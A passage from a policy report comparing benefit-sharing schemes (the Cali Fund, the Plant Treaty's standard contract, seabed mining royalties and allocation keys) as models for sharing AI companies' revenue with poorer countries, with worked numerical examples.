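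The DSI loophole could also reappear in AI, although this too is an inference. Suppose Ethiopia licensed its speech recordings to a developer in return for a royalty on the resulting model. Another company could then train its own model on the first model's outputs, a method called distillation. It would benefit from the recordings without having had them or signed a contract, just as the company with the yeast benefits from a shrub it has never touched. If the first developer released its model's weights, anyone could download them, and a royalty on that developer's sales would not cover what other companies earned from the model.

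The original contract could forbid distillation or require the same royalty from anyone who received the model. These terms would bind the people who agreed to them, but Ethiopia would have to detect breaches by companies in other countries. It would probably have fewer clues than a Nagoya checkpoint gets from a patent application.

A charge on sales, such as a digital services tax, would avoid much of this, because a company would owe it whichever model it used and wherever the training data came from. Ethiopia would give up its claim to a share of sales elsewhere, and it would still risk American tariffs. The charge would also not apply to an Ethiopian hospital that ran a free model on its own computers, but then no foreign AI company would be earning money from the hospital.

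## Voluntary payment into a common fund: the Cali Fund and the Plant Treaty

A common fund also removes the need to trace where data came from. Companies that use genetic data pay into one pool at the same rate, whichever country the data came from, and governments agree on how to divide the money.

With a common fund, governments would expect the company that made the Ethiopian shrub's skin compound in yeast to pay because it uses genetic data, so nobody would have to trace the gene to a particular plant. If the cream were its only product and earned $10 million in profit, a 1% contribution would be $100,000. The royalty in the Ethiopian contract would have been $350,000, all of it for Ethiopia. Ethiopia would get only part of the $100,000, but also part of what every other company paid.

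### How the Cali Fund works

Governments agreed to create the Cali Fund at the 2024 UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, and opened it in February 2025. Two UN agencies run it with the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. According to Dwyer (2025) in *Revealed*, governments expect the pharmaceutical, cosmetics, biotechnology, agribusiness and technology industries to pay into it.

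Only larger companies are supposed to contribute. The Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* lists three thresholds: total assets of $20 million, sales of $50 million and profit of $5 million, each averaged over the previous three years. A company that exceeds at least two of them should pay 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue. These rates are "indicative", meaning they are guidance rather than required amounts.

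The two rates give the same amount when profit is exactly 10% of revenue. If companies can choose, those with higher margins will presumably pay on revenue and those with lower margins on profit, because that is cheaper for them. Dwyer estimates that the drug company AstraZeneca would owe about $54 million a year on its revenue or up to $88 million on its profit, and that its rival GSK would owe between $41 million and $46 million.

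At least half of the Cali Fund's money is for needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, in rich countries as well as poor ones. The rest will be divided among developing countries by a formula that governments are still negotiating.

Many African and Latin American governments wanted a binding charge. Drafts of the agreement used "will" and "shall", according to Dwyer, but the final version says only that companies "should" contribute.

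### What it has raised

By October 2026 the Cali Fund had received $7,085. *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists the three companies that paid: the British firms Prozomix ($5,000) and TierraViva AI ($1,000), and E-BIOM of Belgium ($1,085). Two others had pledged a further $3,571. *The problem with 'zombie funds'* (Chase-Lubitz, 2026) reports that Paul Oldham, the head of TierraViva AI, took part in the early research for the fund.

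A company that just passed the sales threshold would owe $50,000 at the revenue rate, seven times the total the fund has collected. The three payers are therefore probably small firms that governments did not expect to pay, or larger ones that paid far below the rate. In 2025, the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks was the first to say it intended to contribute, but it was not among the three.

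Governments had hoped for much more. A 2024 analysis for the convention put the possible income at between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The range is wide because nobody knows how many companies depend on genetic data. Estimates for a single country also differ. Consultants at ICF told the British government that a compulsory 1% levy on the profits of large British companies that depend on genetic data would raise nearly £64 million, while Dwyer's upper estimates for AstraZeneca and GSK alone total £101 million. This is probably because ICF counted profits made in Britain and Dwyer used worldwide profits. Both British estimates are thousands of times what the fund has received.

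Other international funds, financed mainly by governments, have also missed their targets, though by less. Chase-Lubitz reports that the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for climate change, received about $135 million in new pledges in 2025 against a goal of $300 million. The fund for loss and damage from climate disasters had about $591 million, while its planners wanted $100 billion a year by 2030. In October 2026, when governments met in Yerevan to review the biodiversity convention, donors and investors announced nearly $2 billion in new funding for nature, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). A general shortage of money for conservation is therefore unlikely to explain why the Cali Fund is empty.

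The fund even depends on governments for its running costs. Germany, Norway, Britain and the European Union have paid for much of its setup. Lack of money kept its planned secretariat from opening in 2025, so staff from the convention's own secretariat did the work part-time.

### Why companies hold back

Voluntary payment creates a free-rider problem, because a company that pays helps its rivals as much as itself. Suppose 30 drug companies each owe $50 million a year, and every dollar spent on conservation is eventually worth five cents to each of them because it saves species whose genes they might use. If all 30 pay, the fund spends $1.5 billion and each company gets $75 million in benefits for its $50 million. A company that refuses while the other 29 pay still gets $72.5 million and spends nothing. Each company does better by refusing whatever the others do, so nobody pays and each misses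 a net gain of $25 million.

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French research institute, also says in The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics who helped design the fund's rules, describes a collective action problem too. She once thought that being the first contributor was a prize "just waiting to be won", because investors would admire the company. TierraViva AI became the first contributor with $1,000, and no large company followed.

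But free riding explains only part of the reluctance. In the example, if a dollar of conservation were worth less than about 3.3 cents to each company, all 30 would lose money even if everyone paid. Companies in that position would object even to a rule that bound their rivals too. If companies worried only about unfair competition, they would be asking governments for a compulsory charge on everyone.

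In emails that Dwyer obtained under freedom of information law, the British drug industry's trade association said it "cannot over-emphasise the importance" of keeping payment voluntary. It called the rates unrealistic and urged the British government to discourage individual countries from putting the agreement into their own law. GSK told officials that a payment based on revenue would be disproportionate and could hold back new medicines. It preferred a subscription for using public gene databases, with larger organisations paying more. AstraZeneca declined an invitation to a meeting for possible first contributors. These companies have an interest in making the fund look badly designed, but ICF also expected every version of a compulsory payment to do some harm to innovation. It compared a levy on profits, a flat fee and a subscription, and judged the levy the least harmful.

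Companies also fear paying twice, since national access laws still apply to the same data. A company that contributes is supposed to receive a certificate, and companies want national authorities to accept it. Until they do, contributing to the fund does not protect a company from national claims. Some companies also want assurances about how the fund will spend the money.

Governments also have a free-rider problem. A country that forced its drug companies to pay would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, while the benefits would go to the whole world. Britain launched a "friends of the Cali Fund" group with Chile in 2025 but has not required AstraZeneca or GSK to pay. Pakhi Das, an adviser at the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet, told AFP that no country had a law encouraging contributions or was discussing one. The United States has not joined the convention, so its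 large biotechnology industry is under even less pressure to pay.

Thambisetty blames governments more than companies. She told Chase-Lubitz that the fund has "no definition of success", because governments set neither a yearly target nor an income level below which they would have to rethink it. There will be no full review until the next conference, in 2028.

### What governments did in Yerevan

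Carbon Brief reported that countries approved all the major negotiating texts at the Yerevan conference, which ran from mid-October to October 31, 2026. The Cali conference had run out of time and needed a second session in Rome. The Yerevan conference president's draft decision on genetic data, published by the CBD, left payment voluntary, but delegates may have changed the wording before adopting a final version.

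The draft reaffirmed the rates of 1% of profit and 0.1% of revenue. It also provided for a working group, if money could be found for one, to develop the fund further and report to the 2028 conference in Quito, Ecuador. Three of the questions it left open bear directly on the companies' complaints:

- **The base for payment.** Companies now pay on their whole business. The draft invited views on a charge tied to particular products and services, which would suit a firm that uses genetic data in only one division.
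- **The meaning of use.** Governments have asked "direct and indirect" users of genetic data to pay, and the draft asked for views on what that covers.
- **The value of a certificate.** The draft supported issuing yearly certificates for now, and asked countries what they would need to do to give them legal force.

The draft would let the fund's committee start spending before governments settle the formula for dividing the money, but only once the fund holds $150 million. At its present income, reaching that sum would take many thousands of years. Even if AstraZeneca and GSK both paid Dwyer's highest estimates, one year of their payments would leave the fund about $16 million short.

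The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, warned in its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (Forest & Finance, 2026) that the system must not become another way of "extracting, digitising and commercialising" the South's genetic resources without consent or a fair share. The draft did not settle whether payment should end all other claims on a company, as companies want, or leave countries and communities in control of their data, as these groups want.

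### The Plant Treaty's standard contract

A binding contract does not guarantee much money either. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty) took effect in 2004, and the United States has joined it. Its members pool the seeds of 64 food and fodder crops held in public collections. A breeder anywhere can order samples from a gene bank without negotiating, by accepting the Standard Material Transfer Agreement, a contract with fixed terms that governments approved in 2006. Gene banks have sent out millions of samples this way.

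The contract sets two ways to pay. Under the main one, a company that sells a variety bred from the material owes 0.77% of sales (1.1% less a 30% deduction), but only if it restricts others from using the variety for research and breeding. A patent often does this. The plant breeders' rights common in Europe generally allow rivals to breed from a protected variety, so a company that relies on them alone usually owes nothing. Under the other option, the company pays 0.5% of all its sales of that crop for ten years, whether or not it restricts use of its varieties.

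A company with $100 million of maize sales, of which $20 million came from a restricted variety, would owe $154,000 under the first method and $500,000 under the second. The second is cheaper only if restricted varieties make up more than about 65% of a company's sales of the crop, so most breeders would have little reason to choose it.

The first payment under the contract came in 2018, 14 years after the treaty took effect. Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable-seed company, paid $119,083, which at a rate of 0.77% implies about $15.5 million in sales. Some delay was unavoidable, because breeding a new variety can take ten years or more. But companies could avoid payment by leaving their varieties open to other breeders or by using their own collections.

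Governments have provided most of the money that the treaty's fund has given to farmers. Each year Norway contributes a sum equal to 0.1% of the value of seed sold in the country. This avoids the free-rider problem among Norwegian seed companies, because taxpayers bear the cost and no company puts itself at a disadvantage by contributing. A host state could pay on behalf of its AI industry in the same way, although the record on foreign aid gives little reason to expect large sums.

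Members spent more than a decade negotiating a reform that would cover more crops and have companies subscribe, paying a small share of their seed sales each year for access to the pool. Payments could then begin before any particular variety reached the market. Talks failed in 2019, and another attempt in Lima in November 2025 also ended without agreement on the package. Digital sequence data was one of the disputed subjects. A subscription is worth less to a company that can get the useful sequences free from a public database.

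Under the Plant Treaty, a breeder who wants the living seed must still accept the contract. The World Health Organization's framework for influenza viruses likewise ties companies' contributions to access. The Cali Fund lacks this leverage because the databases are open to companies whether or not they pay.

### What a frontier AI developer would owe

Even a charge on AI as modest as the Cali rates could meet resistance. The fund lists AI companies because of their work with genetic data, which may be a small part of a chatbot developer's business. The table applies the rates to each developer's whole income, as a hypothetical fund for AI might. The last two developers are invented.

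| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly profit | 0.1% of revenue | 1% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (run rate, November 2026) | $50 billion | Uncertain | $50 million | $0 if it makes a loss |
| Anthropic (run rate, October 2026) | $81 billion | Uncertain | $81 million | $0 if it makes a loss |
| Developer with a 10% margin | $200 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| Developer with a 40% margin | $500 billion | $200 billion | $500 million | $2 billion |

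OpenAI and Anthropic would together owe $131 million a year on their revenue, or about 1.6 cents for each person in the world. The $131 million is still more than 20 times what the 22 countries that reported money from access laws received in an average year. Both companies would meet the size test even while losing money, because a company has to exceed only two of the three thresholds. But if they could choose to pay on profit, they might owe nothing.

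A 1% charge on profit would start raising money much earlier than the Windfall Clause. On $200 billion of profit, it would raise $2 billion, against $0.8 billion under the clause's illustrative brackets. The clause would raise more only once a company's profit passed about $1.2 trillion, where its 20% bracket begins. On $2 trillion of profit, the clause would raise $170.8 billion and the charge $20 billion. Which scheme is better for poorer countries therefore depends on how large AI profits become. A pledge could combine a small early payment with the clause's higher brackets.

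### Voluntary pledges by AI companies

The Cali record suggests that large companies will not pay just because governments name a rate and ask. A company that signed the Windfall Clause, by contrast, would owe the money under contract, so the Cali Fund is mainly evidence about whether companies would sign. The Plant Treaty shows how little a signed contract can bring in when payment depends on an event that companies can avoid. An AI company could avoid a windfall threshold by booking profit in a subsidiary that had not signed, unless the contract counted the whole group's profit.

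AI companies might do better than drug companies, but the reasons to doubt it seem at least as strong. In their favor, only a handful of developers matter, so each can see whether the others have signed. Some have also publicly promised to share the benefits of AI, which makes refusal more embarrassing. On the other hand, frontier developers compete harder for money than drug companies do, since they have to pay for computing capacity years ahead, and two of the main rivals may be in countries that distrust each other. Dwyer's interview with Thambisetty suggests that companies care about the precedent as well as the sum. Anthropic could easily afford $81 million, but its lawyers might worry that the rate would later rise or that paying would look like an admission of debt.

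A pledge that takes effect only when rivals have signed too would remove much of the free-rider problem. In the example of the 30 drug companies, suppose the contract binds nobody until all 30 have signed. A company that refuses then gets nothing, because its refusal cancels the scheme, whereas it gains $25 million if it signs along with the others. It is unrealistic to expect every drug company in the world to sign, but five or six AI developers might. A single holdout could still block the scheme, and a new competitor could enter later without being bound by it. The method also fails if companies gain nothing from the fund's work, as may be true of some AI developers. These are inferences from how such contracts work in general, and no AI company has signed one.

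AI companies would probably ask for protection against paying twice, as drug companies have. A developer that contributed to a world fund would want countries to drop their own taxes on its sales, which would be a bad exchange for some countries. In the earlier example, a 3% digital services tax brought one country $7.2 million a year. If that country had Ethiopia's population, it would receive about $2 million from a fund that divided $131 million equally among everyone in the world. Its government would do better to keep the tax, unless the threat of American tariffs had already made the tax too costly to use.

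## Royalties on a common heritage: seabed mining

Payments to the Cali Fund are voluntary, but the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires payments to the International Seabed Authority for mining the deep seabed. The Authority has had no royalties to share because nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially.

### From Pardo's speech to the 1982 convention

Mining companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The HMS Challenger expedition found the first ones in 1873. The richest known area is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific.

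On November 1, 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke to the General Assembly for more than three hours about the seabed. He wanted countries to develop its resources in everyone's interest, "with particular regard to the needs of poor countries", according to Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report for the Authority. Pardo expected mineral wealth of "quasi-infinite abundance". He warned that without rules a few developed states would take it, compete over it and eventually go to war, according to Pecoraro and Shah's *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining* (2026).

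In 1970 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles that called for states to share the benefits equitably. In a report a year later, the UN Secretary-General compared paying governments directly with funding international programmes, and warned that direct payments would be too small to matter much until mining revenue was large.

Part XI of the 1982 convention made the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, created the Authority to manage it, and gave developing countries a way to take part in the mining. A company that applies for a site must propose an area big enough for two mines, pay to survey it, and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the Authority chooses, the company has no reason to make one part worse.

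The Enterprise would need equipment that only a few companies had. The convention therefore required mining companies, if the Authority asked, to sell their technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries that mined reserved areas. Companies would receive a fair commercial price for this "compulsory technology transfer", and the Enterprise could use the rule only if it could not buy equally good technology on the open market.

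The convention also limited seabed production to protect countries that mine the same metals on land. The limit depended on growth in the world's use of nickel.

### What changed in 1994

Industrial states rejected several of these terms, passed their own seabed mining laws, and agreed to recognise one another's mining rights. By the early 1990s enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but few of them had the money or technology to mine the deep seabed. On July 28, 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted an agreement that rewrote much of Part XI.

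| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No state has to finance it, and it must start through joint ventures |
| Reserved areas | Each applicant gives up half of the area it proposes | Kept |
| Technology | Companies must sell it on request | The Enterprise and developing countries must buy it on the open market or get it through joint ventures |
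| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel use | No ceiling |
| Payments | A royalty of 5% of the metal's value, then 12% after ten years, or a lower royalty plus a share of profit | Rates to be set later, within the range for mining on land |

The convention forbids any amendment to the basic principle of common heritage. The 1994 Agreement left that principle intact but removed or weakened most of the terms that would have cost industrial states money. More than thirty years later, the Enterprise has an interim director-general but no mine. Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde (2016) called its future uncertain.

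In return, most industrial states joined the convention. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement but has ratified neither treaty, even though the agreement guarantees a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council to the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect. Developing countries therefore gave up most of their gains, and the country whose objections did most to prompt those concessions still has not joined.

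### What a mining company would pay

Governments have still not settled the royalty. Cooper describes the likely terms as 2.5% of the metal's value for the first five years of production and 7.5% afterward, plus fixed fees of $1.5 million a year. Even the higher rate is well below the 12% in the 1982 text. Pecoraro and Shah report that other proposals under discussion go as high as 40–70%. A royalty that high would probably stop mining altogether.

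Governments that host mines on land usually charge a royalty and also tax profits. On the international seabed, only the "sponsoring state" can easily tax profits. A private company needs a member state to sponsor its application and supervise its work. Because the company can choose which one, sponsors have little bargaining power, as Amadi and Mosnier (2024) explain in *Race to the Bottom*, a report for the research group Planet Tracker. Nauru, for example, agreed to charge the Canadian firm The Metals Company no corporate income tax. Members of the Authority are negotiating an "equalisation measure" so that companies pay similar amounts in total whichever state sponsors them. It resembles the 15% global minimum tax.

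In 2023, consultants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated that one mine would pay the Authority $3.6 billion to $3.7 billion over its life, or $90 million to $105 million a year. The Metals Company plans a site that would produce 2.7 times as much as the mine in the MIT model, so Cooper puts its possible payments at $240 million to $285 million a year. Both estimates assume that the mines work as planned, and no company has mined nodules on that scale.

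### What would reach each country

The Authority must cover its own running costs and pay into an economic assistance fund for developing countries whose economies suffer when seabed metals compete with their own. It can then share the remaining royalties among countries.

Amadi and Mosnier calculated an average share per country from a 2023 model by Daniel Wilde and colleagues, in which two mines pay up to $270 million a year. Running costs and the assistance fund would take about $80 million, leaving $190 million. Divided equally among the 169 countries that were then members, that would be about $1.1 million each, or about two cents a year for each person in Kenya.

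Bombaka and Tippet present a more generous scenario in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, which Greenpeace commissioned and published in February 2026. They assume that three mines open in 2028 and three more in 2031, with a royalty of 2% for five years and 6% afterwards. Their figures are in 2018 dollars, and the table adds an equal division among 169 members. Kenya's share comes from a formula that favours poorer countries.

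| Yearly amount | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of metal | $5.55 billion | $12.6 billion | $16.05 billion |
| Royalties | $111 million | $504 million | $963 million |
| Authority's running costs | $13 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| Assistance fund (25% of royalties) | $28 million | $126 million | $241 million |
| **Left to share** | **$70 million** | **$365 million** | **$709 million** |
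| Equal share for each member | $0.4 million | $2.2 million | $4.2 million |
| Kenya's share | $0.7 million | $3.4 million | $6.6 million |

Kenya would receive about 12 cents per person even in the best years. If the later royalty were 7.5% instead of 6%, an equal share would rise from $4.2 million to $5.3 million. The starting date can be met only if governments finish the mining rules very soon.

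The estimates above leave out a proposed fund to repair environmental damage, because nobody knows how large it would be. If it took 10% of royalties, the amount left to share in the later years would fall from $709 million to $613 million, and Kenya would get $5.7 million. Ten percent might be far too little, since Planet Tracker has put the cost of restoring the seabed at $5.3 million to $5.7 million per square kilometre, more than a company would earn from mining it. At that price, the entire $709 million would restore about 130 square kilometres a year. African governments argue that mining companies should pay for repairs, since the shared money belongs to everyone.

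Planet Tracker and Greenpeace both want to halt seabed mining, so they have a reason to stress how little it would pay. For example, Bombaka and Tippet point out that companies would keep 94% to 98% of revenue, but that is before mining costs, and they say nobody can reliably estimate the profit from public information. However, Cooper agrees with them about the size of the payments. His report, which proposes a fund for the royalties, concludes that direct payments would be too small to make a meaningful difference to most countries.

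Fishing earns some Pacific islands far more than seabed mining would. Bombaka and Tippet cite research showing that the Marshall Islands earned $31 million a year by selling access to its tuna. It would get $11,000 a year from seabed royalties in the first period. The islands can charge for tuna because they control the waters where the fleets fish, but they have only a small share in the seabed beyond those waters.

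### The Common Heritage Fund

Because the payments would be so small, the Authority has been considering a Common Heritage Fund that would pay for ocean research and training. Its Finance Committee discussed the idea in 2023, and in July 2025 member states asked the Authority's staff to develop the fund as "one of the possible ways" to share the money. Direct payments are still an option, and governments could combine the two.

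Cooper proposes a trust account inside the Authority that would initially support ocean science and training related to the deep seabed and the high seas. A formula that favours poorer countries would set the maximum each eligible country could receive, and a country would get the money only after submitting an acceptable project. A second part of the fund would pay for joint training and research centres. To help countries with few officials, the fund would offer up to $15,000 for preparing an application and aim to decide on it within 120 days.

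A pooled grant could achieve more than small cash payments to each government. If the Authority had $250 million to share, Fiji might receive $28,788 in a year, which would not pay for a research programme. With pooled money, a regional centre might train scientists from Fiji and its neighbours. Cooper also argues that the minerals belong to future generations too, so governments should invest the income in lasting assets such as skills instead of spending it. Gu (2026) notes in *The ISA’s approach to equitable benefit sharing* that the fund could also withhold money from governments that might misuse it, for example to finance a war.

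Gu nevertheless worries that the fund would leave less cash for the countries and peoples the convention names as beneficiaries. A landlocked country with few doctors may have little use for ocean scientists. Cooper's maximum amounts could also favour governments that are good at writing applications. Bombaka and Tippet object that no country would be guaranteed a minimum. They think research and training would become the main benefit because there is so little money, not because countries chose them.

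Critics also say the fund would shift the purpose of sharing from reducing inequality to enabling mining. In July 2026, observer groups cautioned against the approach taken in a consultant's report, apparently Cooper's (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

Cooper himself criticises the Authority's draft rules for the fund. Under these rules, the Authority's staff would write project proposals, manage the money for them and monitor the results. The commission that supervises mining companies would also give scientific advice on grants that those companies fund. Cooper recommends an independent review panel and a strict separation between regulators and grant staff.

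The disagreement could delay mining. Legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue that the Authority cannot lawfully approve commercial mining until it has adopted rules for sharing the benefits, according to Mining.com's *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. The Finance Committee released its first draft framework only in 2024, some fifty years after the idea came up in negotiations.

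### Oil and gas on the outer continental shelf

Under Article 82 of the convention, coastal states owe a separate payment on oil, gas and minerals from the outer continental shelf, which lies beyond 200 nautical miles and is not part of the common heritage. Many governments had wanted the outer shelf to be included, but coastal states won control of it and in return agreed to share some of what they earned there.

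A coastal state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. It owes 1% of the value or volume of production in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth. A developing country is exempt if it is a net importer of the mineral it produces there.

Suppose an oil field produces $1 billion of oil a year for 20 years. The coastal state would owe $840 million in total, or 4.2% of the $20 billion. But oil fields usually produce less as they age. If production started at $1 billion and fell by 10% a year, the state would owe about $223 million, or 2.5% of sales, because the payment-free years would cover the field's most productive period.

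No state appears to have paid so far. Cooper (2026) and Gu (2026) still treat the handling of Article 82 money as an open question. Some members of the Finance Committee want the Authority to pass payments directly to governments, while others would put them in a fund. Gu warns against merging these payments with mining royalties because Article 82 money goes to states that have joined the convention, particularly the least developed and landlocked ones, whereas seabed mining is supposed to benefit humankind as a whole.

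Ethiopia is landlocked and one of the least developed countries, but it has signed the convention without ratifying it, so it has no claim under Article 82. It might have a claim to mining royalties, but in its work so far the Authority has mostly taken "mankind" to mean its own members. Pecoraro and Shah explain that paying non-members would give countries less reason to join and contribute, while excluding non-members would give them more reason to mine outside the treaty.

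### American licences and the moratorium

The Authority has granted 31 contracts to explore the seabed, but none for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru used a provision that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. Governments missed the deadline, and in March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would apply to the United States instead.

President Trump signed an order on April 24, 2025 to speed up licences and permits for mining in international waters under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a 1980 American law. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

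The Metals Company gained access to international seabed sites reserved for developing countries by partnering with Pacific island states. It is now seeking American permission to mine the same sites, according to Pecoraro and Shah. Delegates complained that applications outside the treaty overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). If the company mined there under an American permit, the Authority would have no practical way to collect a royalty.

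The Authority is investigating whether some contractors have broken their obligations, and two of them, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, have taken the Authority to an international tribunal. In July 2026 its Council nevertheless extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract. Greenpeace said that data from the company's work under that contract had informed the American application.

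The US government told the July meeting that it had received applications but approved none. It later certified The Metals Company's exploration application as ready to move forward, and conservation groups sued on September 30, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On November 9 the company said it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

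The United States has also awarded its first seabed exploration leases in its own waters, where the treaty's rules on common heritage do not apply. A company had bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the rules bind a country that never joined. Some argue that they do, because the ban on claiming the seabed is worded to cover every country ("no State"), not only members, and nearly every country took part in the negotiations. They also argue that by signing the 1994 Agreement the United States accepted a duty not to defeat its purpose. Their opponents reply that the United States refused to ratify the convention because it objected to Part XI. The common heritage rules were also new in 1982, so they did not simply record what states already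 accepted as law.

Opposition to mining is growing among the Authority's members. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, up from about 40 in December 2025. They want to know more about deep-sea life before mining starts. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, scientists have not formally classified more than 90% of the known animal species. BMW, Volvo and Samsung SDI have also backed a pause.

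Other members want the rules finished quickly. China says the Enterprise cannot work effectively without them. On July 24 the Council agreed on a plan for the remaining work, according to Hong (2026). Many companies have spent much less on exploration than they projected, and they blame the lack of rules.

### Early terms, outsiders and a dependent regulator

The seabed record on sharing is often discouraging, but it is a poor guide to how much a royalty on AI would raise. Seabed payments would be small mainly because the industry would be small. Six mature mines would sell about $16 billion of metal a year, an eighth of the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is $131 billion. A 2% royalty on the two companies' revenue would raise $2.6 billion a year, more than twice what the six mines would pay at 6%. At 6%, the AI royalty would raise $7.9 billion, or nearly a dollar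 for each person in the world.

Seabed mining is a useful test of agreeing on terms early, as the Windfall Clause does by having companies promise to share before they know whether they will have much to give away. Developing countries secured strong terms in 1982, when seabed mining seemed promising but had earned nobody any money. They lost many of those terms twelve years later, still before the first mine. Agreeing early made the terms easier to write but didn't protect them, because the countries with the money and technology could stay out of the treaty. Metal prices and the cost of working in deep water also discouraged mining, so it is hard to know how much the terms themselves delayed it.

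Governments kept the phrase "common heritage of mankind" but dropped the technology rule, the production ceiling and the guaranteed money for the Enterprise. This suggests that negotiators on AI should pay more attention to specific terms than to the principle. An AI agreement that declared the technology to be for everyone's benefit but left the rates to later talks could end up in much the same position.

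Countries that stay outside a royalty agreement would have even more power over AI than they have over the seabed. The United States could undermine the Authority by licensing the mining of Pacific nodules it does not control, whereas most frontier AI companies are based on its own territory. If other countries agreed on an AI royalty without it, American developers would owe nothing under American law, and a developer in a member country might move its rights to an American subsidiary. The Metals Company, whose home country, Canada, belongs to the convention, has similarly applied to mine through an American subsidiary.

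Outsiders still need customers, so an American mining permit is worth less when carmakers refuse to buy seabed metals. For the same reason, an AI royalty collected where customers live would be harder to escape than one that relies on the company's home state to collect it, though the threat of American tariffs would remain.

The Authority also has a financial interest in approving the mining it regulates. Member states fund its budget of about $13.5 million a year, but in July 2026, 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions, and six had never paid anything. Once mining starts, royalties will cover the running costs before any country gets a share. Bombaka and Tippet warn that the Authority should not issue more licences to increase its income. Giving each member an average of $25 million a year would take about 36 mines at the six-mine scenario's later rates, more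 than the 31 exploration contracts the Authority has granted.

An AI authority that licensed frontier models and depended on royalties from them would have a similar conflict of interest, because it could lose income whenever it delayed a dangerous model. Governments could reduce the conflict by funding safety regulation from their own budgets and having a separate body collect and share the royalties. However, the overdue contributions to the seabed Authority suggest that governments might not pay reliably.

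Countries that received the money could also become reluctant to support a pause. A government that backs the seabed moratorium gives up perhaps a few million dollars a year, and possibly nothing for many years. If an AI royalty paid for a large part of a poor country's health budget, its government would have much more to lose by voting to slow AI development, even if it thought the risks were serious.

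## Dividing the money among countries

A global fund needs a rule for dividing its money among countries, which negotiators call an allocation key. The choice of key can matter more to a country than the size of the fund. In the example below, a poor country's share of a $10 billion fund ranges from $1 billion to $9.7 billion, depending on the key.

Each allocation key reflects an idea of fairness. Equal shares for every state reflect the idea that states are equal partners, as they are when they vote in the UN General Assembly. Equal shares for every person reflect the idea that people are the owners, and they give India far more than Iceland. Dividing by inverse income, so that a country with half the income per person gets twice as much per person, is based on the idea that a dollar does more good in a poor country. A key based on need uses a measure of a particular lack, such as the number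 of people without electricity, because average income can hide it. A key based on contribution or origin returns money to the places that supplied the data or the resource, whether or not they are poor.

### Ten billion dollars under four keys

Suppose an AI fund has $10 billion a year to divide among three countries. The first is poor, with 120 million people and an income of $2,000 per person. The second is an island state with 1 million people and an income of $10,000 per person. The third is rich, with 79 million people and an income of $50,000 per person. People in the poor country wrote 10% of the text that AI companies used for training, the islanders wrote 0.2%, and people in the rich country wrote 89.8%.

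- **Equal shares per state:** $10 billion ÷ 3 = $3.33 billion each.
- **Equal shares per person:** $10 billion ÷ 200 million people = $50 each.
- **Population adjusted for income:** divide each population in millions by income in thousands of dollars. The scores are 120 ÷ 2 = 60, 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 and 79 ÷ 50 = 1.58, which add up to 61.68. The poor country gets 60 ÷ 61.68, or 97.3%.
- **Contribution:** multiply $10 billion by each country's share of the text.

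| Key | Poor country | Island state | Rich country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per state | $3.33 billion ($28 a person) | $3.33 billion ($3,333 a person) | $3.33 billion ($42 a person) |
| Equal per person | $6 billion ($50) | $50 million ($50) | $3.95 billion ($50) |
| Population adjusted for income | $9.73 billion ($81) | $16 million ($16) | $256 million ($3) |
| Share of training text | $1 billion ($8) | $20 million ($20) | $8.98 billion ($114) |

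The three-country example exaggerates the island's gain from equal shares. If 190 countries split the money equally, each would get about $53 million. That is still $53 for each islander, compared with about four cents for each Indian.

### Three formulas for seabed royalties

In 2021, the International Seabed Authority published *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, in which the economist Dale Squires and Michael Lodge, then the Authority's secretary-general, compared three versions of the third key.

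The original formula multiplies a country's share of the members' total population by an income weight, which is the average member's income per head divided by the country's own. Ghana had 0.44% of the population and an income of $1,488 a head, against an average of $14,359, so its weight was 9.65. Ghana's share of the money is the product of these two numbers divided by the sum of the products for all 167 members, which comes to 0.66%.

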